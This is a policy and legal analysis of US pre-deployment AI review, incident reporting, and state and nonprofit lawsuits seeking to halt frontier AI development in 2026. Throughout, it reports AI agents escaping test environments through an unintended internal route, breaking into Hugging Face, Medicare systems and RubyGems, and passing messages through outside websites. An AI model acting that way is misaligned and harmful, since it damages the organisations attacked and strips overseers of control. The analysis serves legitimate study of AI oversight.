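Pre-deployment review in the United States is much less open than any of these hearings, and its White House framework is unpublished. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help other attackers, and test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. The agency responsible for Medicare was still confirming and closing the security hole five days after OpenAI's email, so early publicity could have led other intruders to it.

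Developers also need to protect trade secrets, and they may speak more freely in private. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force that Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. He argued that government needs a "candid and comprehensive" conversation with companies that doesn't hold them back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The best evidence for his view is that developers give the Commerce Department's testers versions of their models with the safeguards removed, which they would hardly do if the results went straight to the press. But privacy doesn't guarantee candour, as OpenAI's private email to Australia was less frank than Kwon's public testimony, which came after the scandal.

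De Mooy (2026) makes the strongest criticism of the framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. She agrees that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects to keeping the rules secret as well. The US has long published export control thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without learning how the government tested anything.

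She asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. She wants a fixed maximum length for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop it and explains why. This limit would make the length of a delay much easier to predict, which was one of the quantities that mattered most in the release calculation. Like Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the limit could also let a dangerous model through if the reviewers ran out of time, unless another agency was ready to act.

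De Mooy's concern about access is fairness as well as safety. Roughly 100 organisations had been approved to use restricted models, and nobody had published the criteria. A bank on the list can find its weaknesses weeks before a competitor left off it. She warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. Officials could answer that they need discretion, because publishing exact criteria would help a hostile buyer meet them. But they could publish the kinds of organisation that qualify and give rejected applicants a reason, while keeping their security checks private.

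De Mooy acknowledges that a published threshold might also help developers avoid review. A company can keep its training just below a limit on computing power, then improve the model with methods that use little more. She would therefore use any published number only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do. A published threshold based on the model's abilities would be harder to exploit, since a developer that stayed below it would have built a less dangerous model.

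The arguments for secrecy hardly apply to the number of models reviewed, the length of each review or the outcome. De Mooy wants the government to publish this information every year and to announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction. But she notes that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. Without such disclosure, Congress and the public cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

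### Does publicity make companies disclose less?

A developer watching the events of 2026 could conclude that honesty will be used against it. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack, and a senator used their findings against the company. The FTC sent its first demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had published accounts of their own incidents. Companies already show some caution in what they disclose. OpenAI redacted its report, and Anthropic confirmed several incidents in a report that did not name the systems involved, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

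Overall, companies disclosed more as attention grew. After OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta reported breaches by their own agents. The risk that someone else would reveal an incident probably encouraged this. Reuters, for example, found that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites, according to CNA. But outsiders can count only the incidents that become public, and at the September hearing Senator Andy Kim worried that many might never come to light.

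The usual reply is that a legal duty to report leaves companies no choice. It would also spare an honest company the disadvantage of reporting while its competitors keep quiet. Kwon told the Australian committee that compulsory disclosure would set "clear expectations", because OpenAI had been inventing its own standard. According to RMF24, the White House task force said in October that reporting incidents was not optional, but it named no penalty. Clayton has since called mandatory reporting a priority, and the task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027.

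A duty to report flaws works only if breaking it costs the developer more than obeying it. In the earlier example, reporting a flaw cost the developer $280 million on average. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty for staying silent has to exceed $560 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance is only 10%, it has to exceed $2.8 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, though a company caught hiding an incident would also lose customers and face lawsuits. The European Union's fines, which could reach €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion, would be roughly enough if the chance of being caught were 50%.

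California's duty to report mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not have applied to a break-in that exposed only health statistics. A wider duty would produce more reports than officials could read, unless minor incidents went into a periodic summary. The first report could go privately to the victim and a regulator, then be published once the victim had repaired the damage. This would address the best argument for secrecy.

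The hardest problem is that a company can't report what it hasn't found, and if it has to report only what it finds, it has a reason not to look. Protecting whistleblowers doesn't help if nobody inside the company knows either. A reporting law would therefore also have to make developers keep records of what their agents do and search them regularly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it searched the records of billions of runs, almost two months after the agent broke in.

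## What courts have been asked to stop

The hearings of autumn 2026 left decisions about new models with the companies. Plaintiffs in three sets of American lawsuits want judges to make some of those decisions. Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing models without outside approval, eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves, and four nonprofits want five companies to stop all frontier development. By mid-November no judge had granted an injunction in any of these cases.

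### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June in the state circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four are under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, five are for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud, and the last is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the health or safety of a whole community.

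The Act lets the attorney general sue once he decides that a suit serves the public interest. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide, addicted minors and collected data from children under 13 while OpenAI advertised it as safe. He asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders requiring OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, get parents' consent and warn users. None of the requested orders specifically mentioned new models. In June he wanted OpenAI to pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program" to add parental controls, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

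OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July. One count relied on a federal children's privacy law, and OpenAI argued that states can enforce that law only in federal court. Florida replied that it was suing solely under its own law and had cited the federal one as a standard of fair conduct, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court had sent the case back by 14 September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Florida accused OpenAI of moving the case only to cause delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The move kept the state judge from acting for about ten weeks, during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

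On 28 September, two weeks after the case returned, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that went well beyond his complaint. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without "independent, third-party safety guardrails and approval", according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). His other five requests would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, get parents' consent before collecting young children's data, warn users of the risks at every login, stop the chatbot from claiming feelings or using the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations.

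Uthmeier argued that OpenAI's own leaders had asked for restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his lawyers wrote, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Five days earlier, Altman had agreed at the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make a very strong case that people will keep control of them. The lawyers also quoted Paul Christiano, the newest member of OpenAI's board, who did not think the company was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he meant what he said, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

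The claim that OpenAI consented to an injunction is weak, because Altman endorsed a principle for all companies, not an order against his own. But Florida can use his warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. Courts usually exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove a fact, but they make an exception for statements by the other side's own leaders. The exception probably doesn't cover Jacob Coxon, whom the state also quotes, because he had already left the company when he wrote his warning.

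OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had paused training of its most capable models the Friday before Florida filed, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". He did not offer to let an outsider decide when training could resume, which is the power Florida wants the court to create. The motion was still pending on 13 November, according to court records that Reuters cites in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

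### The suits by eight states

In August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding that OpenAI account for the Hugging Face attack, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October, she and the attorneys general of Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately, each in their own state, so the company has to persuade eight judges.

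All eight states allege that OpenAI broke state consumer-protection law by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The states allege that the chatbot coached residents, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

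The states also want the courts to forbid OpenAI to build self-improving models unless it can guarantee that such systems will act in line with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters. This request has little to do with the harm alleged. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to self-harm without being able to improve itself, and judges normally fit an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved. The states could probably win age checks, warnings and changes to how ChatGPT talks to children much more easily. OpenAI has said it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

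### The nonprofits' suit and California's

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want an order barring the companies from further developing the most advanced models. They allege that the companies' practices create a public nuisance and violate California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* first describes past incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the false murder report to Philadelphia's police, and then possible future harms, up to the death of every human being.

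The plaintiffs rely largely on the defendants' own words, which vary in weight. Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI had built anything, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Dario Amodei estimated last year that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". The most useful quotation may come from Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November, over which investors could sue the company. In it, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

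California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone four days later, also for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control over its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from those practices, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. News accounts of his suit don't mention a general halt to development. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

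### The tests for a temporary injunction

Cases like these can take years to reach trial, so a temporary injunction would affect models now in development far more than a final judgment would. Florida has asked for a temporary injunction. The nonprofits would need to file a separate request, as lawyers for an anonymous woman did against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court in April. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) shows the usual sequence, in which a plaintiff asks for a short emergency order and a hearing on a longer one.

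Florida judges ordinarily require four things:

- a substantial likelihood that the plaintiff will win at trial
- a likelihood of irreparable harm without the order
- no adequate remedy in money
- an order that serves the public interest

Uthmeier argues that he only has to show that he is likely to win, because he is using the state's power to protect public safety under a law that expressly allows injunctions. Florida appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm in some earlier enforcement cases, so he may be right. But judges still have discretion over injunctions, and are unlikely to stop a company's research without considering the consequences.

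California judges deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the injunction than the defendant would with it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but the plaintiff must have some chance of winning. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's supreme court held that if a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Bonta could use the presumption, but the nonprofits can't.

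The nonprofits face a further obstacle in California, where a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally guarantee payment of the defendant's losses, up to an amount the judge sets, in case the order was wrong. If a halt cost each of the five companies $100 million a week, to take an invented figure, a year's delay would cost them $26 billion in total. The judge could set the guarantee far lower, but most charities couldn't cover even a small fraction of that sum. Public bodies in California don't have to provide a guarantee, and a Florida judge can excuse the state from providing one.

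### Likelihood of winning

Florida's best claim is deception. Under the Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers "safe by default", and the state alleges that a child could get past the age limit by typing a false date of birth. A judge could decide whether that advertising was misleading without relying on any theory of superintelligence. New Mexico won a similar case against Meta. According to Tom's Hardware, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty, and the state then obtained a $567 million order to repair the public nuisance.

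The claim against new models is much weaker. The Act covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing something. OpenAI can argue that training a model in California that nobody can buy yet is none of these. It can also argue that a Florida court shouldn't run a San Francisco laboratory whose work serves the whole world. The complaint itself refers to practices "in the State of Florida". It also predates the Hugging Face attack, so the state may need to amend it before relying on the attack.

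Uthmeier can answer that the complaint already objects to OpenAI designing and offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, and that testing has to happen before the product reaches Florida. He can add that OpenAI releases the same models in every state, so an order limited to Florida could not govern how it builds them. This is a reasonable argument for testing a model before OpenAI sells it to Floridians, but a poor one for forbidding the company to train it.

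The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since California's voters changed the law in 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the state's supreme court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time countering an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. An organisation that campaigns for AI safety could make a similar claim if it spent staff time on something other than preparing the lawsuit. The companies will probably reply that these groups would have campaigned against AI anyway.

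Even with the right to sue, the nonprofits may not get a ruling on the merits. California judges can decline a case under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy or supervise a business continuously. The companies can point to SB 53, in which legislators chose disclosure over prior approval. The nonprofits' best reply is that no legislature has permitted a company to create a public nuisance, and that the judge would be applying an existing rule to a new kind of danger.

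### Harm that can't wait for a trial

Florida's case on the harms to children is simple, because money can't compensate for a suicide. But those harms come from a chatbot already on sale, so stopping new models would not protect a teenager using the current one, and it might delay a safer replacement. The five requests about ChatGPT itself would address those harms better.

The state cites the series of break-ins as evidence that development causes harm. According to the motion, agents attacked RubyGems, a service for software developers, in May, but researchers did not reveal until September that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, but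 when a developer repeatedly learns of incidents only after the damage, a judge has a reason to act before the next one.

OpenAI's pause makes the request look less urgent, because a judge may see no need to forbid something the company has already stopped doing. OpenAI can also argue that Florida waited nearly four months after suing to ask for emergency help, although OpenAI's move to federal court explains most of that delay. The state can reply that the pause offers no lasting protection, because the company can end it whenever it feels confident. Courts are often wary of defendants who stop a practice once they are sued, since they may restart it when the case ends. That concern may apply here because OpenAI paused after the June suit, though before the motion. The pause also means an order would burden OpenAI less, at least until the company is ready to resume.

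The tests for an injunction are hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Florida's motion quotes an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, the risk in each year before trial would be about 1%. A judge who asks whether irreparable harm is likely would refuse an injunction on a 1% chance. If the judge instead multiplied that chance by eight billion lives, the expected loss would be 80 million lives a year, and the judge might grant an order that had only a modest chance of helping.

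Courts normally ask how likely the harm is. California's balancing test leaves more room for claims based on a small chance of an enormous loss, so it is probably the nonprofits' best route to an early order. They would still have to defend the estimate of that chance, which is one person's guess, and show that stopping five American companies would reduce it. If other developers carried on, the harm might still occur later or come from somewhere else.

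### The public interest

OpenAI's most important objection here is to rules that bind a single company. An order against OpenAI alone would let Anthropic, Google and others keep training, including on whatever skills OpenAI's researchers had been trying to make safe. The nonprofits avoid this problem by suing five companies, but stopping all five would be much more disruptive. Their suit would also leave out Chinese developers, and the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI heavily for fear of falling behind China. A state judge has no good way to assess whether that fear is justified, because the answer depends on intelligence reports that the court would probably never see.

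California has an economic stake as well. Companies in the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus. A halt would put some jobs and tax payments at risk. Break-ins also harm the public, but a judge can estimate lost tax revenue more easily than the harm from an attack that may never happen.

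OpenAI has argued that people will be safer if many of them have access to powerful AI and society adapts to it. Its leaders compared this to making cars safer by improving roads and enforcing seat-belt and traffic laws. The comparison helps the states more than OpenAI intended, because traffic laws are compulsory and police enforce them. It also does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, which involved experimental models unavailable to the public.

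### Could a judge define "safeguards"?

Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, without relying on another document. A judge who wanted OpenAI to follow the incident practices that federal agencies issued in October would therefore have to write out the requirements in the injunction itself. Breaking an injunction is contempt of court, so a company needs to know in advance what would count as a breach.

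| Order | What the judge would have to define | How the court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Florida: no new models without independent guardrails and approval | What counts as a new model, who may approve it and by what standard | The approver's written decision |
| Eight states: no self-improving models unless aligned with human values | Self-improvement, whose values count and what proof is enough | No agreed test |
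| Nonprofits: no further development of the most advanced models | Where "most advanced" begins | Records of computing use |
| A narrower order: no tests of models without safeguards outside a sealed network | Which tests and which network connections | Network logs and an independent expert |

The eight states' request is the hardest to enforce. It is unclear whether a model that writes part of the program for its successor is improving itself. There is also no accepted way to prove that a system shares human values, and no agreement on whose values those are. If OpenAI could never meet the condition, the order would in effect be a ban, even though the judge had not openly decided to impose one.

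Florida's wording raises fewer philosophical questions, but it doesn't specify what an approver should look for. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data-security programme. The court held that the order was unenforceable because it named no particular act for the company to stop. The ruling doesn't bind Florida's own courts, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning against "guardrails". The state could meet the objection by naming an approver, listing the tests and setting a pass mark. The supervision itself wouldn't be new, since judges already appoint outside experts to monitor companies.

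The total halt the nonprofits requested would be the easiest order to supervise, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it would show up in the records. A judge could borrow the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from California's law. But a total halt would also do the most damage if the judge were wrong.

Bonta's allegations suggest a more modest order. He objects that OpenAI tested models with their safeguards removed in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. A judge could forbid such tests on any system with a route to the internet and appoint an expert to read the logs. The expert would also need to look for unexpected routes, because OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through an internal program that the company hadn't meant them to use that way. The nonprofits would regard such an order as a failure because it would let OpenAI keep building models, but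 the company would know exactly what it had to do.

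## Courts and regulators compared: whose threat is credible

By mid-November 2026, Florida had waited more than six weeks for a ruling on its request to restrain OpenAI, while the Commerce Department had gotten Fable 5 taken offline in less than a day. A developer choosing a launch date therefore has more to fear from a trade official than from a judge, at least in the short run. But a court order is harder to escape than an official's letter. Courts can also strike down what officials do, so the credibility of a regulator's threat depends partly on whether a judge would let the regulator carry it out.

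### How the two differ

| | Regulators | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for an export-control letter, months for an EU evaluation | Days or weeks for an emergency order, often years for a judgment |
| Proof needed | In US trade law, officials' own view of the risk; in the EU, an evaluation before any order to reduce a systemic risk | Evidence that the plaintiff will probably win and that harm is likely |
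| Expertise | Technical staff, or access to government testers | Witnesses for each side, and sometimes an expert the judge appoints |
| Who can start a case | Officials, sometimes after a private tip | Anyone the law allows to sue, including a charity or a customer |
| Scope of the order | A whole market; in US trade law, foreigners everywhere | The parties to the case and, usually, the conduct proved |
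| Publicity | Often none until the order, and sometimes none then | Filings and rulings are normally public |
| Penalty for disobedience | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches of US export law | Contempt of court, with repeated fines and sometimes jail |
| Room to negotiate | Wide, and in private | Wide until the judge rules, narrow afterwards |
| Political change | A new minister or president can reverse course by letter | An order outlasts an election, but a new attorney general can drop a pending case |

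Regulators have less of an advantage in expertise than they appear to. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, it claimed that the company could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March but dropped it from his next declaration a week later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon has far more engineers than any court, but it applied the label without letting Anthropic check its reasoning.

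Courts and regulators also differ in how easily a competitor can use them. Amazon, which sells its own AI models, only had to warn Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Fable 5. According to Axios, he was already involved with Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. To stop Fable 5 in court, Amazon would have had to show that it had been injured, file its evidence and let Anthropic's lawyers question its researchers.

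### The argument that regulators threaten more credibly

This argument has three premises: regulators act within hours, they need little proof, and they can repeat a threat.

The premise that regulators act faster than courts is the easiest to defend, since Lutnick's letter to Anthropic arrived on the day he telephoned. Judges can also issue emergency orders within a day, but someone has to prepare a lawsuit first, and the judge will usually want to hear from the company. A better objection is that few regulators are this fast. The premise is true of American export controls and of data-protection authorities with urgent powers, such as Italy's, but not of the EU's AI Office, which would normally have to evaluate the model first.

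The second premise is that officials need less proof. Commerce could restrict Fable 5 without showing anyone its evidence, whereas Florida has to persuade a judge. This makes the threat easier to carry out, but it gives a developer less reason to improve its model, because officials who can act on thin evidence of danger may do so even when there is good evidence that the model is safe. In the release calculation, p is high and Δp may be close to zero.

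The third premise is that regulators can threaten the same company again. Between February and June 2026 the Trump administration penalised Anthropic over its Pentagon contract, opposed its plans for Mythos and restricted Fable 5. A plaintiff who loses or settles usually can't sue again over the same events, although attorneys general in other states can still bring their own cases. But repetition can also weaken a threat. Schelling argued that for a threat to work, the target must believe that giving way will spare it, and Anthropic's concession on Mythos in April did not prevent further action in June. A legal settlement offers more certainty, so a company may pay more for one.

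The premises show that a developer should believe a threat from the export-control office more readily than one from a state attorney general, but not that the more credible threat will produce better safeguards.

### The argument for courts

Those who find the threat from courts more credible can point out that court orders are public, disobeying one is contempt, and nobody can negotiate one away in private.

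A judge has to give reasons that competitors, customers and later courts can read. Outsiders can also file briefs. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic against the Pentagon on behalf of five organisations, including the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a related case, which they could hardly have done in a private meeting at the Commerce Department. Before the judge rules, however, the public can see only allegations and requests. Because developers know that most lawsuits end in settlement, a demand for a total halt may worry them less than a private call from an official who asks for less.

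A judge can hold a company in contempt and fine it until it obeys, and can jail individuals in serious cases. In 2021 a federal judge ordered Apple to let app developers send customers to payment methods outside its App Store. The order took effect in January 2024. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed it and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges. The threat of these penalties had not stopped Apple from following its own reading of the order for 15 months. Regulations can also carry severe penalties. A wilful breach of American export law can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

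The third premise is the most persuasive. Lutnick ended the controls on Anthropic with a letter after private talks, whereas only a judge can lift an injunction, even if both sides want it lifted. But before a court grants an injunction, the plaintiff can bargain as freely as any official, as Ireland's regulator did with X.

Regulators' advantages are greatest before a ruling, so they matter more to a developer deciding whether to launch next week. The advantages of courts mostly begin after a ruling, which gives a developer more reason to think about courts when deciding how to test its models over the next three years.

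### One jailbreak, three authorities

Suppose an American company releases a model with strong hacking abilities. The same day, a competitor's researchers find a prompt that gets past its safeguards and makes it write working attack code. They send identical reports to the Commerce Department, the EU's AI Office and a state attorney general, who takes the report to a judge.

| What each could order | Trade official | EU AI Office | State judge |
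|---|---|---|---|
| After one day | A licence requirement for access by any foreigner, under threat of prosecution | Documents and answers to questions | A short emergency halt to sales in the state, if the attorney general has sued and shown that harm is imminent |
| After one month | A longer, narrower or lifted licence requirement | Access for an evaluation; it could also make commitments from the company binding | A temporary injunction lasting until trial |
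| After one year | A permanent entry on the export-control list | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover | Continued restraint under the injunction; a final judgment is unlikely so soon |

On the first day, only the trade official is likely to do anything that matters. The attorney general's consumer-protection claim would more readily support an order to correct misleading advertising than an order to withdraw the model.

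Suppose the company replies, as Anthropic did, that eight other models can write the same code. The trade official can answer, as officials did in June, that the other models are less dangerous overall. The AI Office would have to examine how much this model adds to the risk. The judge would also have to ask whether stopping one model would prevent any harm if attackers could use another. The company's best defence therefore counts most with the judge, who would hear it weeks after the trade official had cut off the company's customers.

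After a year, the company has probably replaced the model. A European order to withdraw it would protect hardly anyone if it was on sale for only six months. But the AI Office could make the company keep a binding commitment to test its safeguards, and a judge could forbid misleading safety claims. Both measures would apply to later models. A letter like the one to Anthropic applies only to the models it names. Fear of the trade official would therefore mostly lead to delays and quick fixes, while fear of the slower authorities would give the company a reason to keep better records and test more thoroughly.

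### When an informal threat is unlawful

American courts limit threats by officials mainly through the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. The commission sent a wholesale distributor notices that listed unsuitable titles, thanked it in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books and returned its unsold copies.

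In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a commission's notices amounted to unlawful censorship, although the commission had no power to ban anything and argued that it had only given advice.

The court applied the same rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its breaches if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their legal powers to coerce a company into punishing its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as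 a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

The White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 is a borderline case by these tests. Lutnick had the power to carry out a threat, but there is no account of him making one. A court would also first have to accept that limiting a model's release suppresses speech.

The rule is also weak because the company under pressure often has little wish to sue. Bantam Books and three other publishers sued while their distributor complied, and the NRA sued while its insurers dropped it. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about payments to Backpage, a site that carried sex advertisements, and both companies cut it off within days. Backpage sued, and an appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop, but that took about five months.

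If OpenAI doesn't want to challenge a request, only customers who had to wait for the model are left to do so. They would have to prove that the request caused the wait, which social media users failed to do in their case over pressure from the Biden administration. OpenAI's own safety reasons for a staged release would make that very difficult. Even a win may not deter officials much. An appeals court later found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

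### Challenging a formal order

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. The decision has to be final, which the Supreme Court defined in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as completing the agency's decision-making and having legal consequences. Lutnick's phone call to Amodei would probably have failed this test, because the legal consequences came with the letter.

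Officials can't avoid court review just by acting informally. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later argued that he could not have meant this literally because he had no power to order it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's California case, replied that the law exists so that courts can review decisions outside an agency's powers. She treated the post as a decision because it took effect immediately and Hegseth had called it final. But she rejected one claim against five agencies, including the Commerce Department, because their steps to drop Anthropic's products weren't clearly final. An agency that keeps its measures provisional is harder to sue, even if customers have already started to leave.

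Export controls are even harder to challenge. The 2018 statute that authorizes them exempts the department's decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the statute, but judges are reluctant to second-guess national-security officials, who may also rely on classified evidence. The main objections to the Fable 5 order were that it did not fit the rules Lutnick cited, and courts would have given those objections only the narrowest form of review.

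A developer could argue instead that blocking software restricts speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, finding that source code was protected speech and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a decision.

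Bernstein wanted to publish code that people could read. A company selling access to a model publishes neither its code nor its weights, so it would probably have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to accept this argument from the chatbot company Character.AI. A company could lose even if a court accepted the argument. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the law forcing TikTok's sale affected speech but upheld it on security grounds. A free-speech claim is therefore likely to fail against an order aimed at a model's hacking ability, but it would be much stronger against one aimed at the opinions that the model or the company expresses.

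### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic tested that last argument after its dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the government, or might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits.

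Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's post followed a little over an hour later, and the formal designation came on 3 March. The threat was credible but did not change the company's conduct, probably because Anthropic saw the demand as a betrayal of its founding purpose. The two penalties also contradicted each other, which Judge Lin later cited as a sign that officials did not really regard Anthropic as dangerous.

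Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Its California case concerned a 2010 procurement law and the wider bans. The other concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of being notified (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

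Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction after 17 days. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, though it expected Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The judges weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

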